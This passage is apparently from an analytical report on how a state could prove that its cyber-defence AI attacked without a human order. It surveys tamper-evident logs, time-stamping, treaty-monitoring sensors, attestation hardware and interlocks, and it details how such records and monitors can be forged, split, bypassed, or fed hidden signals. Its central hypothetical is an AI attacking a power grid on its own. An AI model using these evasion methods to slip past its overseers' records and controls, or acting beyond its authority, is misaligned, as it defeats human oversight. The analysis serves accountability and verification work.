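The main check in Kamimura's format is that every strike the AI recommends has exactly one human response, such as an approval, a rejection or an abort. A log with 40 recommendations and 39 responses would fail. But the check doesn't cover weapon releases, even though the format has an entry for them. If a weapon fired with no recommendation, or after the commander had rejected the strike, the log would still pass as complete. These are the cases State A would most want the log to show. Matching every release to an approval, as the rule in *Faramesh* would require, should fix this.

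The sample code also shows that a log can pass verification while containing a false entry. In the demonstration, a colonel rejects a strike near a school after a 70-second review. The program simulates the review by adding 70 seconds to the start time, but it timestamps the rejection immediately, so the entry dates the decision more than a minute before the review ended. The log still passes both of the program's checks. The error is harmless in a demonstration, but a real system could record a careful review that never took place.

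The sample program uses one key for both the AI's recommendations and the commander's decisions, so whoever runs it could enter an approval in the name of a commander who never saw the request. It also uses a message authentication code as a stand-in for real signatures, and Kamimura tells users to replace it before deployment. State A would also have to give each officer a separate key.

With separate keys, someone must decide which key belongs to whom. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for civilian AI agents, uses a list of trusted identities, and its documentation warns that whoever controls the list makes that decision. State A's military would control its own list, so after the attack it could change the list to attribute an incriminating signature to a junior officer. It should therefore deposit a hash of the list with the notary in advance, and a new one whenever the list changes.

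Outside deposits also make these logs useful to a rival. *Hearsay* (2026), which rates the records that AI agent software keeps, gives full marks only to logs that an outsider can check against something the software did not write. The software's own signature is not enough. Kamimura's format could meet this standard if a body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross held a hash of the whole log, as Kamimura suggests. The evidence would still not cover undisclosed logs. The same limit applies to *CATP* (2026), a design for signed receipts that show what an AI agent had permission to do.

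In Blycha and colleagues' design, allied forces could record their national restrictions in a shared agreement, and each side's interlock would apply them. But State B is not an ally and has no obvious reason to trust State A's registry.

Testimony may be harder to fake than documents. Malik and colleagues worry that a government could easily fabricate a written notice to its legislature, so they want legislators to question, in closed session, the staff who reviewed the authorisation. Follow-up questions could expose a reviewer who never saw the file. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight. A neutral investigator could question State A's officers in the same way, if State A agreed.

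### A treaty rule that comes close

Nobody seems to have published a logging scheme designed to show that a state did not order an AI attack. The designs from 2025 and 2026 are meant to show that people controlled an AI system, or to help an organisation investigate its own failures.

The closest proposal for how a state could clear itself is a draft treaty rule in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026). The rule would hold a state responsible for what its autonomous cyber system does unless the state can show that the system was under enough human control when it was deployed and that the harm came from an action "outside the system's programmed operational parameters". This is more generous to the deploying state than the existing rules on state responsibility.

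Nayak and colleagues measure human control with a score from 0 to 1. It combines how well the state understands the system (25%), can predict it (25%) and can override it (30%), whether there is time to intervene (10%), and whether anyone can audit it afterwards (10%). With their illustrative figures, the pass mark is 0.7*p* + 0.28, where *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian.

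A hypothetical well-run defensive system, used for comparison, scores 0.91, which is enough if *p* is 0.9 or lower. Since State A must pass at deployment, the relevant targets are presumably the ones it permitted. If its list included a power grid, *p* would be 1 and the pass mark 0.98, so even this system would fail, however good its log was. If the list contained only military machines, State A might pass, and the attack on the grid would fall outside what it had permitted. The rule therefore depends on what State A permitted before the attack, which is the right thing to test, and State A has to supply that information.

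However, the log counts for little in the score. A system that kept no record of its actions would get nothing for auditing, but could still score 0.90 if it were perfect in every other respect. That would pass at *p* = 0.85, where the threshold is 0.875. Nayak and colleagues say that assessors should also check each of the five parts separately, but their treaty text mentions only the total. Under that text, a state could meet the first condition with a system that left it no evidence for the second.

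## How a command record could be forged, and what prevents it

In every design so far, State A builds or runs most of the equipment that produces the log, so State B will want to know how State A could have faked it. State A might alter an entry after the attack, write the whole log afterwards, keep two logs and show each audience a different one, or record something false from the start. Cryptography can expose the first three if outsiders received the right hashes early enough, but it can do very little about an entry that was false when it was entered.

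### Altering an entry

Suppose State A's log holds about a million entries, and State A wants to soften the watch officer's 23:05 instruction from "strike back at" to "block". Each entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing the 23:05 entry changes its hash and every later one. State A can recompute all of them in seconds, and the new chain will look consistent. The change can be detected only if the notary in State C already holds a later hash from the old chain, which won't match the new one.

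Chains are also clumsy if State A wants to show only one entry. State B has to follow the chain from that entry to the deposited hash, so State A must supply a hash for every entry in between. In a log of 1,048,576 entries with 32-byte hashes, State A would have to supply about 17 megabytes of hashes on average.

A Merkle tree needs far less. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until, after 20 rounds in total, a single hash remains, called the root. State A deposits the root.

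To prove that the 23:05 entry belongs to the log, State A hands over the entry and 20 hashes, one for each round. State B hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes and hashes again, then repeats this with the other 19. If the final hash matches the root that the notary holds, the entry is in the log exactly as State A disclosed it. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and State B does not read any of the other 1,048,575 entries.

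*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log of this kind, designed for a situation close to State A's, in which nobody trusts the party that keeps the log. In a log of 80 million events, the prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was included by sending 3 kilobytes of data, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

State A can also use the hash tree to prove that it has only added entries to its log. Suppose the notary holds the roots from 01:00 and 02:00. For a log of about a million entries, State A sends at most 40 more hashes, which the notary uses to rebuild both roots. If the rebuilt roots match the ones the notary holds, every entry in the 01:00 log is still in the 02:00 log, unchanged. The notary could run this check every hour without seeing any orders.

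Crosby and Wallach warn that if the keeper of a log knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root. They suggest that random checks can be enough, because a keeper who tampered regularly would almost certainly be caught. But State A may only need to tamper once. If the notary checked one hourly root in ten, a single alteration would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. The notary should therefore keep every root, so that State B can ask for a check on each hour of the night in question.

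### Writing the whole log afterwards

A Merkle tree does not prevent back-dating, because a tree built at 06:00 looks the same as one built during the night. Only the outside deposit prevents it, and State A must make the deposit before it has a reason to lie.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) worked out how to make such deposits. They started from the laboratory notebook, in which scientists write dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages and which a notary may stamp regularly. A digital file can be altered without leaving the marks that tampering with a notebook tends to leave. In their basic scheme, a time-stamping service adds the date and time to the client's hash, signs the result and returns it as a certificate, so the service does not have to store anything.

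State B might suspect that State A has bribed the notary in State C. Haber and Stornetta address this by linking the certificates that the notary issues. Suppose the notary issues certificate 5,001 to State A at 02:00. That certificate includes data from certificate 5,000, which belongs to a bank. The next certificate, 5,002, belongs to a hospital and includes State A's hash. If State A and the notary later substitute a different 02:00 log, its hash won't match the one in the hospital's certificate. State B can ask the hospital for that certificate, then ask the holder of 5,003 for the next one, and check as many later certificates as it likes.

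Haber and Stornetta see only one way to cheat, which is to prepare a chain of fake certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. A dishonest company would find that difficult, but a government could set up dozens of front companies as clients.

Publishing the hashes makes a fake chain useless. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining everyone's hashes into a tree and publishing the root in a newspaper, which libraries would then preserve on microfilm. Even if State A could bribe a notary, it could hardly replace every library's copy. A company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to the Decentralized Thoughts blog post *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding a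 New York Times with the current hash circled in red.

A daily newspaper can't date the log precisely enough for this case. A hash in the morning edition can't show whether State A's log existed at 02:10 or was written at 03:00, before the presses ran. Bayer and colleagues note that recording the timestamping service's broadcasts more often gives more precise times. State B, or a university in State C, could save a new root every minute.

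Haber and Stornetta's other scheme uses witnesses instead of a central service. The client's software uses the document's hash to pick witnesses from a public directory, and each witness signs the hash and the time. State A can't choose friendly witnesses directly, but it can keep making trivial changes to a false log, such as adding a space, until the hash picks only its friends. If half the directory would lie for State A and each hash picks 20 witnesses, this takes about a million attempts. A computer can easily make that many, but not the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> needed with 100 witnesses.

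Haber and Stornetta say that the number of witnesses stays manageable even if 90% of the directory is corruptible. By the same arithmetic, State A would need about 660 witnesses at that level to give State B as much protection as 100 give when half are corruptible. Collecting 660 signatures might be acceptable for a patent application, but it is a lot to do every few minutes.

Old deposits can also become weaker evidence, because breaking a hash function casts doubt on every time-stamp that relied on it. This matters for a standing authority that a commander signed years before the attack. Both time-stamping papers mention Ron Rivest's MD4 hash function as reasonably secure, but cryptographers have since broken it. State A can renew an old time-stamp with a newer method if it does so before the old one fails. It has to stamp the document and its certificate together. The 1991 paper suggested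 stamping only the old certificate, but the 1992 paper corrected this because a forger who could find two documents with the same hash could then swap one for the other.

### Keeping two logs

State A could also keep two versions of the log from the beginning and deposit each with a different notary. In one, the AI blacks out State B's grid without instructions. In the other, a colonel orders the attack at 01:50. State A shows the first to State B to avoid retaliation, and the second to an ally worried about whether State A can control its AI. Each reader checks the signatures and the deposit and finds nothing wrong.

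The web has a similar problem. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company vouches that a key belongs to the bank. A careless or dishonest company might vouch for an impostor. Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. But a dishonest log operator could show the impostor's certificate to a customer and hide it from the bank.

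Observers can detect a split log by comparing roots. If a customer and the bank hold different roots for a log with the same number of entries, and the operator has signed both, they can use the two signatures to prove to anyone that the operator cheated. If one log is longer, they can ask for a short proof that it extends the other, which an operator who has split the log cannot produce. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that Certificate Transparency uses the kind of tree that Crosby and Wallach described.

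State B and State A's ally could catch State A in the same way if they talked to each other. Hourly exchanges of roots between the notaries would be safer, because they would discover the split on the first night the two logs differed. Crosby and Wallach require each root to reach at least one honest auditor, and they mention publication as an alternative, since everyone then receives the same root.

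Military users may dislike publishing roots even though a root contains no readable orders. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each root comes with the number of entries so far. If State A's log usually grew by 4,000 entries an hour and suddenly grew by 40,000, State B would know something was happening. State A could hide this by adding dummy entries in quiet hours so that the log always grew at the same rate.

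State A could also claim that the two logs belong to two different systems. Having two systems is normal for an armed force, and two signing keys would make the claim more plausible. State A should therefore declare, before any incident, which log and which key belong to its cyber-defence AI. Otherwise it could keep many logs and disclose the least incriminating one.

### Recording a falsehood from the start

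Suppose that at 01:50 the colonel orders the attack aloud and has a clerk log "routine check, no instructions given". The clerk signs the entry, the software adds it to the tree, and the notary receives the root at 02:00. Every check described above will succeed, because the entry hasn't changed since the clerk wrote it. The clerk's signature doesn't show that the entry is true, and State A controls the clerk's key. The AI might also log false accounts of what it did.

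Crosby and Wallach trust the people and programs that submit entries to follow the rules at the time of submission, and accept that a malicious one could "insert garbage". They want to stop anyone from hiding or changing an entry later, even if its submitter starts working with the keeper of the log. That trust makes sense for a firm that logs its customers' transactions, but in State A's headquarters the people submitting entries and the people keeping the log work for the same employer.

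The same assumption weakens another useful feature of their tree. State A could flag every instruction to attack, and the tree could then prove that a list of the flagged entries was complete without revealing the others. State A might even be able to prove that its log for that night contained no flagged entries. But Crosby and Wallach rely on whoever submits an entry to flag it correctly, and a clerk who recorded an attack order as a "routine check" would not have flagged it.

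How much State B should worry about false entries depends on what State A's officers knew when they made the entries. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that handles many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company time-stamps every document on the day it is created, it will be too late to change the incriminating ones once anyone knows which they are. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable".

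If the AI attacked on its own, nobody knew at 01:50 that there would be a blackout, so nobody had a reason to falsify the log or knew which entries to change. If State A planned the attack, its officers knew exactly which entries to falsify, and could have written an innocent log at noon and deposited its roots on schedule. Time-stamping protects State B from a cover-up that started after the blackout, but not from an attack that State A planned together with an alibi. State B therefore can't tell from the log whether the AI attacked on its own or State A planned the attack.

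A time-stamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time. Bayer and colleagues explain that an entry must contain something nobody could have predicted to show that it did not exist earlier. This is why kidnappers photograph hostages with the day's newspaper. The notary in State C could broadcast a new random number every minute, and State A's recorder could include it in each entry. This achieves little for typed entries, because State A could prepare the text at noon and leave a gap for the number, but it is more useful for video. If the number appeared on a screen beside the operator's hands, State A would have only a minute or so, before the next deposit, to edit it into prepared footage.

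A better solution would be to have a device, rather than State A's officers, record events directly and sign the records with a key that State A cannot extract. Arms-control engineers tried to build something like this during the Cold War.

### Sensors for a nuclear test ban

Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptographic work at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote the 1988 paper mentioned earlier about trustworthy treaty data. The problem it addresses came from proposals to ban nuclear tests. The United States would want seismic sensors at Soviet test sites to detect explosions, and the Soviet Union would want the same at American ones. Simmons calls the country where a sensor is installed the "host" and the country that relies on its data the "monitor."

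The host wants to read everything the sensor sends, because a foreign device on its test site might be used to spy. The monitor wants to know that the host has not forged the data. If the monitor accuses the host of a secret test, other governments need reason to believe that the monitor did not invent the evidence.

A single secret key can't meet these demands because anyone who can check a message can also forge one, which is also why a message authentication code would not convince State B. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, notes that the monitor could hand over the key after each message, but until then the host would have to trust that the message contained nothing extra. With public-key methods, the host can have the reading key from the start and check every message before forwarding it, but still can't forge one.

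That leaves the outside governments. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how one side might disown a signed message by claiming that the official responsible for it had defected and that the signature was forged. The engineers solved this by having the sensor package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* lists a related property of Simmons's final scheme, which is that no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data.

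Protecting the package was fairly simple. According to Anderson, engineers fitted the seismic sensors in a steel tube, put the tube into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The assembly was so solid that the seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig it up. Random inspections provided another check.

The side that had not built the sensor could still suspect it of hidden functions. One proposed remedy was for the builder to make several and let the other side dismantle a sample. If the builder makes ten and the other side chooses nine to take apart, a single rigged device has a one in ten chance of being installed. If the builder rigs two or more, the other side will take apart at least one of them, though it still has to recognise the tampering.

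For a command record, State A would be the host and State B the monitor, with State C among the governments that need convincing. It is hard for a host to fake the shaking of the ground under a sealed sensor. But a recorder in State A's headquarters receives only what State A sends down the cable, so State A could connect it to a decoy console even if nobody could open the recorder.

### Messages hidden in signatures

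Simmons also found a reason for the host to distrust a sensor even when it could read the sensor's messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. In Anderson's description of the plan, trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one bit, missile or no missile, with a signature that the United States could not forge.

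Ten more bits would be enough to identify the silo a message came from, and a Soviet first strike could then concentrate on the silos that held missiles. Simmons realised that the signatures could carry those bits. His example is a sender who secretly has two encryption keys while the host believes there is only one. Messages encrypted with either key decrypt to the same text, so the host sees what it expects. The receiver works out which key the sender used, and reads one as 0 and the other as 1.

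Many signature methods leave even more room for a hidden message, because they use a new random number each time, so the same message can have a huge number of valid signatures. The sender can keep trying random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature match the hidden message, which takes about a thousand attempts. Simmons showed that two signature methods from the 1980s could each carry a hidden message as long as the visible one. Another mathematician broke one of the two methods a week after the conference where Simmons presented this, but the idea of hiding messages in signatures did not depend on that method.

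Sources disagree about how serious the danger was in 1978. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency thought the trick worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. It also mentions an apparently knowledgeable reader on Cold War missiles who doubts Simmons's account of the background. Simmons wrote the version the blog relies on some 20 years after the discovery, using notes he no longer fully understood. The mathematics is undisputed, and the United States never used the missile scheme.

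State A would have the same worry about a recorder that State B had helped to build. If the device signed a hash every minute and hid ten bits in each signature, it could leak 14,400 bits a day, or about 1,800 characters of text. That is easily enough to give State A's targets or the location of a command post. Where this risk is unacceptable, Anderson recommends a signature method that doesn't use a random number, such as RSA. Each message then has only one valid signature, so the device can't hide data in its choice of signature.

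### Attacks on attestation hardware

State A will probably run its AI on servers, where the closest modern equivalent of Simmons's sealed package is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is supposed to keep its data and computations safe from the rest of the machine. The processor signs its attestations with a secret attestation key. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended developing such security features for AI chips, partly to make developers' claims easier to verify.

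Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with these protections. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) lists AI, finance and defence contractors among the users. According to the article, the makers' assurances hold even if an attacker fully controls the core of the server's operating system.

Someone who can open the server can defeat hardware attestation. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. It requires physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek reported, and a device placed between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases from "fully updated machines in trusted status". With those keys,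 they could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips and run AI workloads without any of the protections.

Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier. They worked on servers with DDR4 memory, according to RedGem, and TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

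Some attacks have worked without opening the machine. CacheWarp, a 2023 attack listed in a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, defeated one of AMD's protections using only software. In February 2025, Google found that AMD was using an insecure hash to check the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that run inside a processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode and compromise the hardware that was supposed to verify the software running on it.

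A bank that rents cloud servers can reasonably accept the risk from TEE.fail, because it mainly worries about hackers and perhaps a dishonest technician, and the cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. State B is in a much worse position, because State A, the suspect, owns the machine and employs the guards. State A can have a team of engineers take a server apart for months before it plans an attack, and it can easily afford the device used in TEE.fail, which costs less than $1,000.

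With a stolen attestation key, State A could put a valid signature on a statement that the server was running version 12 of its defence model at 02:14, when it was running a model built to attack power grids. Depositing the statement with the notary immediately would not prevent this, because State A could sign the false statement at the time.

Attestation would still be evidence against some kinds of cheating. If the notary expected a statement every few minutes, a government that had not extracted the key before the attack would find it hard to forge the one for 02:14. A small country using rented servers abroad might never get the physical access needed to extract the key. If the accused state is a major military power with its own data centres, State B should assume that it could have done so.

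Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so China would have little reason to rely on their chips to authenticate the US military's command records. If China used the chips in its own systems, it might worry about what else they could do.

### Joint hardware, seals and inspections

State A could answer some of these objections by letting others build part of the recorder. One chip could come from State A and another from State B or State C, and both would have to sign each entry. State A could not forge an entry with its own chip alone, so each state would need to trust only the part it contributed, as Simmons's rule requires. However, State B's chip would be in State A's building, and after TEE.fail, State B would have to consider whether State A could extract the chip's key.

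Seals are meant to stop State A from opening the box unnoticed. Anderson describes one that American weapons laboratories developed for nuclear warheads. An optical fibre is wrapped around the object, and an alarm goes off even if the fibre's length changes by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Control devices for nuclear weapons can erase their codes when they detect tampering. A recorder with similar protection would destroy its signing key if somebody cut into it. The notary would know from the missing signatures that something had happened, though State A might blame a power cut.

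Building such protection is expensive and difficult. Tests on one American control device showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived its self-destruction, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart. The command device that accompanies the US president is thick partly because a shaped charge might otherwise disable its defences before it could erase the codes. State B would want to know that its chip had been hardened this carefully against physical attack, and ordinary server processors have not been.

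Dismantling samples also works less well for chips than for seismometers. An inspector can see a second transmitter inside a steel tube, but a modern processor has billions of transistors, and changing a few of them slightly might be enough to leak a key. A simple recorder would be easier to inspect. It only has to hash, sign and keep time, so State A and State B could choose an old, well-understood chip for it and leave the AI on State A's servers.

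Inspectors would then have to visit regularly to check that the seals were intact and the cables still went to the right machines. In 2007, a crew from the American nuclear forces mistakenly loaded six missiles with live warheads onto a plane, although the procedure included several independent checks. According to Anderson, the people in the storage area used an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the portholes, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing with the live missiles. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. Inspectors from three countries would find it harder to collude, but each might still assume that the others had checked the seal.

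State A may refuse to let foreign inspectors near the servers. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would be less intrusive. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers them for checking how an AI developer uses its computers. The taps could sit between server racks or where traffic leaves the building, and an automated process or a trusted third party would analyse the copied traffic. The analysis might show that the data centre runs only approved models, or that evaluators tested the real model and not a decoy.

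A tap on the inputs and outputs of State A's cyber-defence AI would provide a record that State A's own officers did not write. State B would need to be sure that all the relevant traffic went through the tap, and State A would need to be sure that the tap could not send its secrets abroad. They could not settle this after the blackout, so they would have to agree on the equipment and install it while they were still on reasonable terms.

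## Showing that no order is missing from the record

State A's record can be genuine and still lack the order State B is looking for. Somebody may have deleted the entry. The colonel may have given the order through a route that nobody logs, such as a telephone, a courier, a conversation in person or a second computer network. Or the attack may have come from an AI that State A never enrolled in the scheme. Cryptography works well against deletion, but it does much less about unlogged orders and nothing about unenrolled AIs. Completeness is therefore the hardest of the six premises to establish.

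### Deleted entries and proofs of absence

Numbered entries and outside deposits expose most deletions. If State A removes the colonel's 01:50 order, it leaves a gap in the numbering. If it then renumbers the later entries, the log no longer matches the notary's 02:00 deposit. State A can delete an order without leaving a trace only before the next deposit.

State A can also prove that a particular entry is not in the log, without disclosing the rest. *A BUD You Can Count On* (2026) describes how to do this when the entries are in order, by showing the two consecutive entries between which the missing one would have stood. Suppose State A files its instructions alphabetically by the system they concern. An order about the Northport substation would have to be between the entries for "mail gateway" and "payroll server". State A discloses those two entries and uses a hash tree to prove that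 they are consecutive. *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) offers similar proofs for web certificates, which can show either that a log lacks a particular certificate or that it has none for a given website owner. State A could likewise prove that its log contains no order about the substation, or nothing from the colonel.

These proofs cover only one log. If the colonel gave the order by telephone, "mail gateway" and "payroll server" would still be neighbours, and the proof would still check. *A BUD You Can Count On* describes a system with some protection against omissions because many computers, called validators, each derive the same log, so one of them can't leave something out unnoticed. State A's log lacks this protection because it has a single author.

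The same design keeps only the last value written under each heading in a batch of entries. A command record built this way would lose an order that the colonel gave at 01:50 and replaced with "stand by" at 01:52, so State A's log would have to keep every version.

### Machines that check one another

One remedy for a log with a single author is to have several machines record the same messages and compare their records. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that does this for networks whose machines belong to organisations that may not trust each other. For example, the machines might record headquarters sending the instruction "block intruders" to the server that runs State A's AI.

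1. Headquarters adds the instruction to its own hash-chained log. It sends the instruction with a signed summary, which gives the entry's number and hash.
2. The server checks the signature, logs the message together with the summary, and returns a signed summary of its own log. Each machine can now prove that the other logged the message. Neither can invent a message from the other, because it would need the other's signature.
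3. The summaries go to witnesses, which are other machines assigned to watch these two. A witness asks the server for every entry between the oldest and newest summaries it holds. If the server has deleted an entry or kept two logs, its answer won't fit all the summaries it has signed.
4. The witness runs a reference copy of the server's software on the logged inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs. A difference means that the server did not do what its software should have done.
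5. If the server doesn't answer, other machines treat it as suspect until it does.

PeerReview gives two guarantees. First, if a machine breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest machine, the honest machines eventually either get proof against a machine involved or suspect it permanently, though that machine may be an accomplice rather than the original culprit. Second, a machine that follows the rules can always defend itself, so no honest machine will ever hold proof against it or suspect it forever. *AUDITA* (2026) extends this defence against false accusation to groups of AI agents, where responsibility can be a matter of degree.

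Both guarantees hold only if the software always produces the same output from the same inputs, messages eventually arrive, and nobody can forge an honest machine's signature. Each machine must also be honest or have at least one honest witness.

A military command network could handle the system's overhead. On a file server, signing and checking added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request. In a test with four file servers and two witnesses for each, a server's capacity fell to about a third of its normal level, because it also had to repeat the work of the servers it was watching. In an email system with five witnesses per machine, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second, and each log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email system could support about 130 machines with full guarantees if up to a tenth were dishonest, or more than 10,000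 if users accepted a tiny chance of missing dishonest behavior. Re-running a large AI model would take far more computation than re-running an email server, but logging the messages between headquarters and the AI would take few resources.

The honesty assumption is much harder for State A to meet. In one of the paper's examples, machine C breaks a rule in a message to machine B. Machine A sees only B's next message, which is correct, so B can hide C's fault by not reporting it. The paper argues that a fault no honest machine can observe has little practical relevance. That is fair for a file server, but State B has to worry about unobserved messages between State A's machines, because one of them may be the order to attack.

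If headquarters sends the order at 01:50 and neither machine logs it, their logs will still agree, and State A's other machines, acting as witnesses, will confirm that they do. The first guarantee first applies at 02:14, when the attack reaches an honest machine in State B. An honest witness, if there is one, might then re-run the server's software and find that it should not have attacked on the logged inputs. That would prove the server misbehaved, which State A has already admitted, but it would not show whether the cause was a fault or the missing order.

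Adding witnesses doesn't help if State A runs all of them. *TNIC* (2025) moves parts of PeerReview into trusted network cards, but it still assumes that either a machine or at least one of its witnesses is honest.

State C could supply honest witnesses, but they would need to read the log to check it. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore advise against checking the parts of a system that handle sensitive information. In State A's headquarters, the orders would then go unchecked.

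Even an honest witness can't verify what enters a machine from outside the network. The paper gives the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, which nobody could detect without other stations nearby or a satellite image. Similarly, if a console reports "no instructions entered", State B would need an independent record of what the operator typed to check it.

### Interlocks and permissive action links

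Another approach is to make unlogged orders useless. The interlock in Blycha and colleagues' design checks an AI's actions against coded rules, but an interlock could also let the AI act only on a logged order. When the colonel enters an order, the recorder logs it and returns a proof that the order is in the record. Without a valid proof, the interlock keeps the AI's outgoing connection closed. The colonel can still telephone the operator, but the connection will stay closed until one of them logs the order. State B would then have to trust the device instead of the officers.

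Web browsers use a similar rule. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) explains that under Certificate Transparency, a browser accepts a website's certificate only with proof that the certificate is in an appropriate log. An impostor therefore gains little from a certificate issued in secret.

The best-known military comparison is the permissive action link, which stops an American nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the correct code. The earliest versions were combination locks with three or four digits. Later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The designers worried most about somebody bypassing the lock, so they buried it deep inside the weapon and made the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with it. An interlock for State A's AI would likewise have to cut the AI off from the network if anyone removed it.

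A permissive action link is only a lock, and a correct code doesn't show who entered it or on whose instructions. It also protects a weapon that sits idle almost all the time, whereas a cyber-defence AI acts all day, and no officer could approve every connection it blocks. The AI would need standing authority, and the interlock would have to check whether each action fell within that authority.

The Modern War Institute at West Point calls the actions that a weapon's software may take without fresh human input its "permission state", and warns that this can become a target in electronic warfare. In its example, a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area for a target, loses its data link and correctly restricts what it may do, but then the link comes back intermittently. If the software widens its permissions again too readily, an enemy with a jammer might influence what the drone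 does without anybody giving an order. The interlock should therefore log every change in permissions and what triggered it.

Interlocks are also likely to be loosest in a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American nuclear safeguards focus on preventing use before the president authorises it, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike. It says no command system can combine the flexibility war requires with tight control. State A's commanders would face the same choice between flexibility and control. If they logged a broad permission on the first night of a confrontation, the interlock would then allow many attacks that nobody had individually chosen.

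### The interlock dilemma

Suppose that on the night of the blackout, State A's AI had an interlock meant to let it act only on logged orders, and the log contains no order. Since the AI attacked anyway, the interlock must have failed. State A therefore can't use the interlock to show that no unlogged order got through, because a failure that let the AI attack with no order might also have let it attack on the colonel's telephone call.

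A working interlock doesn't help State A prove its denial either, because the log must then contain an order or permission that covered the attack. If State A gave that permission three weeks earlier, the denial is false. If an intruder entered it with a stolen key, the denial is true, but State A has to prove the theft. Interlocks are still worth installing because they may well prevent attacks, but they can't show that an AI attacked without an order, since an AI can do that only if the interlock fails.

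State A can reasonably reply that separate devices can restrain an AI and record what people tell it. The interlock controls what leaves the AI, while an input recorder keeps everything that enters it. If the AI finds a way around the interlock, the recorder may still be intact.

A phone call between a minister and a colonel can't make the AI attack until somebody passes the instruction to it, so State B doesn't need a record of every conversation in headquarters. A complete record of the AI's inputs would contain any order that could have caused the attack.

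*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that could do much of this. The device taps every cable between a data centre and the outside world, hashes the data passing in both directions, and sends only the hashes to an inspecting party. The data centre's operator stores the original data and must produce it on request. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

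The device changes the traffic to remove hidden signals, but it doesn't control whether the AI may attack, so a failed interlock would not by itself damage the record of inputs. No one has yet tested the design in practice, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

How far the reply helps State A depends on why the interlock failed. If the AI exploited a software fault in the interlock, a separate recorder that the AI could not reach should be unaffected. If someone opened the cabinet and disconnected the interlock, that person could have tampered with the recorder too. The worst case for State A is that the AI got around the interlock through a cable with no tap on it, because network connections carry traffic both ways and an order could have come in through the same cable.

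State B can partly test for this with its own evidence. It will probably have captured some of the attack traffic, and State A's stored data should contain matching traffic from 02:14. A match would show that the recorder covered the connection the AI used for the attack. If the traffic is missing, the AI had an unrecorded connection, and State A cannot claim to have logged every input. A match still wouldn't rule out another cable that carried only the order. The comparison would also be harder if the AI had sent the attack through other computers that changed or re-encrypted the traffic.

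The recorder also has to start from a known state. An officer might have loaded the order a month before State A installed the taps, with instructions to wait until 02:14. Neither that order nor one typed at a console inside the data centre would cross a tapped cable. Inspectors would need to check the software and stored data when recording starts, and State A would have to put every console on the far side of the taps.

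An order can also be very small. Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop an operator from smuggling out the results of large secret computations, and they write that making it impossible to leak even single bits is "likely futile". They place no limit on hidden messages going in. Ten bits are enough to choose one target from a list of 1,024, and an officer could hide them in the wording of a routine maintenance report. The record would contain the report, with every hash correct, but State B would not recognise it as an order unless it knew the code. State B could therefore have a complete record and still wrongly conclude that nobody had ordered the attack.

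According to the paper's calculations, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who misreports 0.1% of records. But State A might need to falsify only one record, so State B should check every input from the relevant period.

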